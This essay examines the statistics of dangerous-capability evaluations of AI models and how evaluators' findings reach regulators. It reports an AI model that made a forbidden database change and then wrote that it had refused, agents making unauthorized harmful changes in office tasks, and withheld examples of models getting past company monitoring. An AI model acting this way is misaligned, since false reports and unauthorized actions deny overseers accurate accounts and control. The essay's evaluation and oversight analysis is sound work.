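The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small rates, $\ln(1-p_0)$ is about $-p_0$. At 95% confidence, ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 trials without a success, and $n$ trials without a success rule out rates above roughly $3/n$.

The approximation is poor for ten runs per task, the number the British institute usually does, where the exact limit is 26%. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten might still succeed on about one attempt in four.

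AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed "Cooling Tower", a cyber range in which a model attacks a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would fail all ten attempts about half the time.

The 95% confidence level describes how the test performs, not the probability that the capability is absent. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would have a less than 5% chance of failing all 299 trials, so an official who initially saw a 30% chance that the model had the capability would lower that to about 2% after a clean result.

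### When a low rate is not absence

Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a good chance of at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The 299-trial test would probably miss a success rate of 0.1%, since a model with that rate has a 74% chance of failing every trial. The test would correctly show a rate below 1%, but the model would still be useful to an attacker who could keep trying.

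The threshold should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a regulator wants an attacker with $B$ attempts to have at most a 5% chance of any success, the threshold has to be about $0.05/B$. Testers then need about 58 clean trials per attacker attempt, or about 58,000 trials for 1,000 attempts. That may be practical for short questions that a computer can grade, but hardly for a cyber range that takes an agent hours.

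The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone with 1,000 protocols for making a toxin, only one of which works, would have to test them in a laboratory, and might run out of money or get caught before finding the right one. A success rate of 0.1% could therefore be low enough to treat the capability as absent for the toxin but not for the break-in. A single success-rate threshold for all dangerous capabilities would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

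### Occasional successes, early stopping and many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) develops the one-sided test for dangerous capabilities. Its exact tests also cover cases where the model sometimes succeeds. If the model succeeds once, testers can still support the claim that its success rate is below 1%, but they need 473 trials instead of the 299 needed when it never succeeds.

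Evaluators have to choose the number of trials in advance, however. Suppose they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 if they see one success, because one success in 473 would have been good enough had they planned 473 from the start. A model with a 1% success rate would then pass about 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% they meant to allow.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which sets the rule for stopping early in advance. Testers pick the threshold, say 1%, and a lower rate they would accept as absence, say 0.1%. After each trial, they calculate how many times more probable the results so far are at the lower rate than at the threshold. Each failure raises this ratio slightly, and each success divides it by ten. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, they declare the capability absent if the ratio reaches 19 and abandon the claim if it falls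 to 1/19.

With these numbers, a model that always fails passes after 326 trials, and each success adds about 254 more. A fixed-length test would need 628 trials to give a model with a 0.1% success rate the same 95% chance of passing. In general, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test that allows a few successes. No test can pass a model in fewer than 299 trials, because a model with a 1% success rate would too often fail every trial in a shorter test.

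The risk of wrongly declaring a capability absent also grows with the number of capabilities tested. Suppose a model can do 20 dangerous tasks, each at a 1% success rate, and evaluators run 299 trials of each. The chance that they wrongly declare at least one capability absent is about 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities, which in this example raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 299 to 597. The other correction uses a method by the statistician R. J. Simes, which considers the results in order of strength and is usually less demanding.

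A regulator who will approve a model only if it fails every trial of all 20 tasks needs neither correction for that decision. If the model could do even one task 1% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of being approved. The corrections matter when a report makes 20 separate claims and the regulator might rely on any of them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones with negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An underpowered test has little chance of establishing that a capability is absent, even when it is. In the extreme case of ten trials, no result could show that the rate is below 1%.

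### How far a clean sheet should move the odds

A pass or fail at 5% does not show how much evidence a test provides. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks instead how much the result should change someone's beliefs. Kaur writes about how often models produce harmful outputs, but the same mathematics applies to how often they succeed at a dangerous task.

Kaur compares an unacceptable rate $p_u$ with an acceptable rate that is half as high, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. The evidence in a clean sheet, meaning $n$ trials without a harmful output, is the ratio of its probabilities at the two rates:

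$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds, so a smaller ratio means stronger evidence of safety. To get the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_u/2)\right]} \approx \frac{-2\ln \tau}{p_u}$$

A fixed testing budget limits how far any one result can shift the odds. Kaur calls this limit the budget's *evidential ceiling*. The table shows how many clean trials Kaur calculates are needed to meet each of three standards of evidence.

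| Unacceptable rate | To halve the odds | To keep the chance of missing it below 5% | To cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet all three standards at a 1% rate but none of them at 0.1%. A clean result is 0.77 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is barely evidence against the higher rate. It would lower an official's probability of that rate only from 30% to 25%.

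A regulator who wants to know whether the capability is absent would compare a 0.1% success rate with zero. The likelihood ratio is then 0.59, and the official's probability that the model has the capability falls to about 20%. Kaur's figures somewhat understate how much a clean result supports absence, but 520 trials are still far too few to justify believing in it.

Kaur uses the formula to find which harm rates are too low for any practical benchmark to test. If a rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from 100,000 independent trials can't halve the odds that the model has that rate. The limit is about half that if the comparison is with a harm rate of zero. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical risk is this rare, but thinks that if one is, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

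Kaur also finds that a test with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. At a 1% harm rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. This comparison would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all because, as Kaur accepts, one reproduced success can answer that question and clean results can't.

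The calculations so far apply to tests that use fixed prompts. A skilled team can learn far more from each trial. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try hard to make a model misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all with clean results, to give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

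When a campaign succeeds against most safe models as well as most unsafe ones, its failure is weak evidence of safety. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would be only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and five such failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations. In hacking tests that automatically confirm each break-in, false alarms should be rare, so the value of a null result depends almost entirely on the detection rate. A biology grader who accepts protocols that only look plausible may raise many false alarms.

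Kaur warns evaluators against counting every prompt in a campaign as a trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed. To estimate the detection rate, evaluators also have to try the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur thinks laboratories routinely create such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

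### Testing a long task in steps

Agents rarely complete long dangerous tasks, such as acquiring their own computing resources, so testing the whole task repeatedly is expensive. Evaluators can split the task into milestones, set up the situation at the start of each one, and run the agent from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong a claim a clean result from these tests supports.

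They use results published in 2024 for two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a task with four milestones, each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. If a model's success rate is the same at every milestone, its 40 failures rule out a rate above 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The model would then pass all four in a row at most 0.088⁴ of the time, or about 6 times in 100,000. Unequal rates that fit the results would give a lower figure. Testers who ran only the whole task would need about 61,000 failed runs to rule out the same rate.

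The saving is enormous because the probabilities multiply, but how much of it survives in real use depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let $p$ be the success rate at each of $k$ milestones and $B$ the number of attempts, counting each try at one milestone separately. When success is rare, the probability of completing the task is approximately

$$B p^k \;\text{ if every failure sends the agent back to the start,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if it keeps its progress.}$$

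For the Gemini results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%. It could make 169 attempts if it has to start again after each failure, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted proof. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To support a claim that the chance of success in a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean runs for an agent that has to start over, but about 16 million for one that keeps its progress. A human attacker can often save an agent's work and resume from there. A regulator concerned about misuse should therefore assume that the agent keeps its progress unless something, such as defenders locking out an intruder, forces it to start over.

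The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the prepared test, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The milestone tests don't check this assumption, which fails if the same hidden factor affects every step. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of choosing the right approach, and that approach then gets it through all four milestones. Multiplying the four pass rates would give a success rate of 1 in 10,000, but the real rate is 1 in 10. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

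### What a single run misses

Many evaluators of AI agents run each task only a few times. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often a single run would miss a problem. Unlike *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the study concerns accidental damage by agents doing office work, so it measures what agents tend to do rather than what they can do.

Khurdi tested nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated company system, in 2,128 runs. After each run, software compared the company's database with its original state to find harmful changes that the agent had no authority to make. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for an advisory board to approve a change. At least one model from each of the six model families did damage on this task, but no model did damage in every run of any task.

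Among the models Khurdi used to develop the tests, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage. On average, a single run of one of these combinations would show no damage 80% of the time. Among the models Khurdi held back, the figure was 57.5%, but it is based on only five combinations.

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, or about 16%. At that rate, auditors would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. But the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5.3%, in which case they would need about 55 runs.

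Khurdi concludes that testing before release can't certify agents of this kind. The data support the weaker conclusion that a single run can't, since 18 to 55 runs are practical for many office tasks. The 80% figure also shouldn't be applied to agents in general, because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage in some runs but not others.

Repeated runs don't help if the grader misses the damage each time. In 12 of its 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals.

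### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. But evaluators often give a model the same prompt many times, or write many prompts from one template. If one attempt fails for a reason that also affects the others, the extra attempts add less evidence.

Suppose 5% of possible prompts get a model to succeed at a type of task one time in five, and the rest never work, so its average success rate is 1%. The table shows how likely evaluators are to miss the capability with 300 trials, depending on how they spread the trials across prompts.

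| Design | Probability of seeing no success |
|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 5% |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 25% |
| 3 prompts, 100 times each | 86% |

An evaluator could truthfully report 300 failures in all three cases. Only the first design justifies the 1% bound.

Tests for unsafe responses suggest that real results can be concentrated like this. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no unsafe response in three samples, while a small number produced most of the unsafe responses. For any single combination, three clean samples rule out only unsafe-response rates above 63%.

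Kaur gives a rough correction for prompts that come in families. If each family has $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a family is $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper limit from a clean sheet rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur regards this formula as an approximation and recommends models that represent the correlation directly.

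Published reports often lack the information needed to make the correction. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave a response that was worse than a fixed refusal, but readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of those four prompts, about half the responses were harmful, so responses to the same prompt were clearly not independent.

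Researchers can also learn from prompts that haven't yet worked. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce dangerous chemical or biological information. They mostly calculated this from the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, so they didn't have to wait for a harmful answer. They converted each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and found that the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They extended the line from the ten highest scores to estimate how effective the best prompt in a much larger set would be.

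When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of predicting the most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the evaluators and don't adapt after a failure, so it could badly underestimate the risk from a determined attacker. But it can reveal that a model that gave no harmful answers in testing is close to producing them, which counting harmful answers can't do.

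*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to predict a lower limit on how many responses to a new prompt it will take to get an unsafe one. The limit should hold at a stated rate. This is useful when the probability of an unsafe response is around one in a million, because evaluators who sample ten responses per prompt will almost never see an unsafe one.

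### Why more trials cannot repair a bad test

In the worst case, the trials all fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool. Let $s$ be the probability that the set-up can't reveal the capability even if the model has it, and $p$ the model's success rate per trial if the set-up works. The probability of a clean sheet from a capable model is then

$$s + (1-s)(1-p)^n$$

However large the number of trials $n$ becomes, the probability that a capable model fails them all never falls below $s$, the chance that the set-up hides the capability. Suppose an official starts with a 30% probability that the model has the capability and puts $s$ at 20%. If a capable model would succeed in 1% of trials when the set-up doesn't hide the capability, 299 failures lower the official's probability to about 9%. A million failures lower it only to 8%. If evaluators instead halve $s$ to 10%, 299 failures lower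 it to about 6%. Once evaluators have a few hundred clean trials, they should probably spend the rest of their budget on checking or varying the set-up.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a more general limit on claims that a model performs correctly on every input in a large set, such as every sum with numbers up to a certain length. If evaluators see only the model's answers, the number of tests needed to rule out mistakes on untested inputs grows with the total number of inputs divided by the number the model could get wrong, so testing soon becomes impractical. The same reasoning applies to ruling out rare successes by a model that fails on nearly every input.

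The theorem allows for models whose mistakes could be anywhere, so it is less discouraging when evaluators have good reason to think that success on one input goes with success on similar ones. Wu and colleagues show how such connections help with a different claim, about a model's average performance in each of several environments. The number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of environments if nothing connects them, but only with the logarithm of that number if one set of test questions can represent them all reasonably well. An evaluator who tested a model in English could therefore extend a null result to Kiswahili by showing that the English tests represent what people would ask in Kiswahili. Without that evidence, no number of English trials would put an upper limit on the model's success rate in Kiswahili.

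## Whether an evaluator's findings get to the regulator

Suppose an outside evaluator runs a good test and finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The evaluator's contract with the developer, the developer's review of the draft, or the evaluator's own judgement about how much to say could each keep this finding from the official who will decide about the model. When a test finds no dangerous capability, the result goes through the same steps and can lose its qualifications.

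### Where a finding can stop

Some findings never exist because the developer refuses access. Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer that grants access can still refuse specific requests. Anthropic kept that right when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). But nobody needs permission to test models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement".

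The agreed scope of an evaluation can also prevent an evaluator from investigating a possible finding. A team brought in to test a company's monitoring might notice signs of an unexpected hacking ability but have no right to pursue them. In the study of research speed, METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself, although it hadn't asked to.

Confidentiality terms may also limit which findings reach the regulator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. The process also included a "silent exit option" and a high bar for contesting redactions. If a silent exit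 means that a company could withdraw without readers learning of it, readers can't infer from a company's absence what METR found there.

A developer may also ask for a delay. A finding that reaches the regulator a month after its decision cannot inform that decision, even if the evaluator eventually publishes the finding in full.

Self-censorship is harder to observe. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. An evaluator who wants to test the next model might choose softer wording or postpone an awkward question. No contract would record this, and the evaluator might not be fully aware of doing it.

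Finally, a right to publish does not oblige an evaluator to tell a government anything. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for how evaluators working inside AI companies should report what they find. A serious finding could therefore go only to the developer, in a private report, without anyone breaking a rule.

### What silence is worth when the evaluator cannot speak

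If an evaluator can't tell the regulator about a capability, the regulator will hear nothing whether or not the model has it, so the silence is no evidence that the model lacks it. Such an evaluator doesn't meet Goldberg's requirement that a source would have reported the matter, however good its tests are.

Let $p$ be the regulator's prior, $d$ the test's detection rate, and $r$ the probability that a finding gets from the evaluator to the regulator. Assume for now that the regulator wouldn't expect to hear about a clean result either, and that there are no false alarms. After silence, the probability that the model has the capability is

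$$P(C \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1-dr)\,p}{(1-dr)\,p + (1-p)}$$

Take a prior of 30% that the model has the capability and a detection rate of 90%. If every finding gets through, hearing nothing from the evaluator lowers the probability to 4%. If half get through, it falls only to 19%, and if one in ten does, to 28%. If none do ($r = 0$), it stays at 30% however good the testing is, because $d$ appears in the formula only multiplied by $r$.

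METR has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees all the leading companies and would speak up if something really concerning were happening. It hasn't promised to warn officials, so they can't count on hearing from it.

If a regulator knows that a model was tested but sees no published result, the silence can be evidence that the model has the capability. Suppose evaluators publish 90% of their clean results but only 50% of their alarming ones, because developers object more to the latter, and suppose 300 of 1,000 tested models have the capability. The tests detect it in 270 of the 300, and 135 of those findings go unpublished. The tests miss it in the other 30, and three of those mistaken clean results go unpublished. The 700 models without the capability all test clean, and 70 of those results go unpublished. The regulator therefore sees no result for 208 models, and 138 of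 them (66%) have the capability, compared with 30% of all the models tested.

In the same example, a clean report that does appear is still good evidence, leaving a probability of about 4% that the model has the capability. So a regulator needs to know when an evaluation starts. Otherwise it can't tell whether a report is missing because nobody ran the test or because somebody withheld the result, and the two call for opposite reactions.

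### The terms now in force

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Such embedded evaluators work inside the company but for someone else, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. The six METR staff have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

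OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes those tests as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. The new assessors see more of the company than those teams but keep to an agreed scope.

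The table adds the terms of two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's review on automated research, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR may disclose that it did |
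| Anthropic's six embedded METR staff | Nearly what the company's own risk team sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than the embedded team | Limit publication more than for the embedded team |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | What the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Giving up the veto is probably the most valuable of these concessions. A veto can suppress a review without leaving any sign that it existed, whereas readers can allow for a redaction they know about. METR's right to disclose redactions is therefore almost as important. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could also disclose whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. Limiting redactions to "narrow" ones is a less certain protection, because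 a single sentence can contain the most important evidence in a report.

None of these terms entitles a regulator to anything. They determine what the public may read, and officials who have no other access to the findings read only the public version.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers don't want. The argument combined several claims. The models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. Anthropic considered severe misalignment that it didn't know about very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. And if models misbehaved in ways the company knew about, or only in certain contexts, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

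Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the terms for embedded staff, so it could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

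Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

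METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low largely because it judged that the models couldn't do enough damage, and much less because it was confident that the company would notice and stop a model that could. An official who heard only that METR agreed might approve a more capable model on that basis. The approval would then depend on Anthropic's ability to notice and stop a dangerous model, which is the part of the company's argument in which METR had the least confidence.

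The withheld examples were less reassuring than the published evidence, but a reader who knows that a report has gaps may assume that the missing evidence resembles the rest. Anthropic need not have intended this. Describing how a model got past the company's monitoring could help an attacker, or another model, do the same, while describing monitoring that worked is usually safer. Even an honest security review will therefore tend to remove bad news more often than good, and the public version will look better than the private one.

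One review can't show how often that happens or how much it matters, but METR's other review of the same Risk Report provides a second case. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher.

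METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most of the METR team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR regretted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

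Public readers can at least see where they are relying on METR. In an October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report in May 2026, it published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. An official can use these documents to identify which conclusions to ask about, but not to check them.

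Jurkovic and colleagues saw more than the public did, but they too depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. If the company had left an incident out of its internal report, a review based only on that report couldn't have revealed it. The embedded staff are better placed because they can look at internal systems themselves.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator with full rights to publish may still be lenient with a developer that pays it. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it admits that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's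 programming tool.

Anthropic thinks evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that view. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law restricts those auditors' conflicts of interest, and AI evaluators have no equivalent rules yet.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive financially if it fell out with any one developer. But money can't replace access to unreleased models, and METR could lose access to Anthropic's next one if it published a finding that Anthropic disliked.

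Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

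The criticism describes METR's powers fairly, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what METR will say, since the October review was blunt about a company that could have vetoed it. Still, outsiders see only the reviews that were published, so they would not know if a developer had vetoed a harsher one.

The choice of evaluator may matter more than the fee. A developer that can pick among several outside evaluators can avoid the strict ones without influencing any report. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the evaluator itself or by limiting the choice to evaluators that meet a standard.

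The EU's AI Office is working on such a standard. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop, and published its report that October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess large-scale risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants mostly welcomed the proposal, but they raised some concerns and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office calls the report its current view, which may change.

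A score like this would help an official decide how much to trust a test. It would also help identify evaluators who can't report their findings, if it counts restrictions on disclosure as influence. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by whether evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. A university laboratory might have excellent biologists and take no money from a developer, but be barred by a confidentiality agreement from telling anyone what it found. The AI Office could deal with this by scoring the contract as well as the evaluator.

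### Telling the regulator what the public cannot know

Developers have good reasons for keeping some findings private. A regulator can use a report that a model can help make a toxin, but the prompts and protocols that prove it would also help someone trying to poison people. A description of a gap in a company's security could help someone exploit it before the company closes it. Anthropic also treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

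There can also be safety reasons for keeping trade secrets. Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's November review by saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, though it could still be right.

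Each outside evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is also another place from which those secrets could be stolen. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed the organisation's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would then have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Rival companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Published evidence would also expose incompetent evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who worked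 on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and notes that METR's report on the break-in left out its prompts and code.

Even before this argument is settled, an evaluator could send the regulator everything in confidence and publish everything except the developer's legitimate secrets. The developer could redact the public version, but no confidentiality term would restrict the regulator's copy. The evaluator would send that copy at the same time as it sent the developer the first draft, so that nobody could soften the wording first. The regulator's copy would include clean results as well as alarming ones, any access requests the developer refused, and any scope limits that stopped a promising line of inquiry.

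For the misalignment review, this would have given an official the examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. For a capability test, it would bring $r$ close to 1 for every finding the evaluator was willing to write down. It wouldn't eliminate self-censorship, because an evaluator who fears losing access may be just as cautious in a confidential report. A regulator could reduce that fear by guaranteeing continued access to evaluators who report unfavorable findings.

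The main objection is that developers might respond by letting fewer evaluators in. Most outside testing still depends on their consent, and a company that now speaks freely to METR might say less if every document went to the EU's AI Office. This objection is much weaker where the law lets a regulator demand information, as the AI Office has been able to do since August 2026. Elsewhere, a regulator may have to choose between broad access with restricted reporting and narrower access with full reporting. Narrower access with full reporting will often give better support for a belief that a capability is absent, because the regulator at least knows which tests took place.

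Private reporting also prevents the scrutiny that Cotra wants. If outside scientists can't see the evidence, the regulator has to find the mistakes itself, so it needs staff who can follow a cyberattack log or a virology protocol. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, which helps with expertise in general, but the Office needs somebody else to check METR's own reviews.

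## How long a negative result stays valid

A report that a model can't do something dangerous describes one version of the model, tested during particular weeks. It helps a regulator only if it arrives before the regulator decides and still holds for the version people end up using. These requirements conflict, because testing early gives the regulator time to act on the result but also gives the developer time to change the model.

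### How long outside testers get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that testers often get much less. Most of the examples in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked the results. The figures for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from METR's own reports.

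| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
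| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. Developers often don't disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical.

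Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. This lack of time weakens null results more than positive ones, because evaluators need reruns to tell whether a failure came from the model or a faulty set-up.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the necessary experiments would take too long to develop. METR (2026) ran only a few tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks.

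*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biology and chemistry tests, proposes that developers state how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before release. It treats a window of only a few hours or days, as in some past releases, as a sign of hurried risk management.

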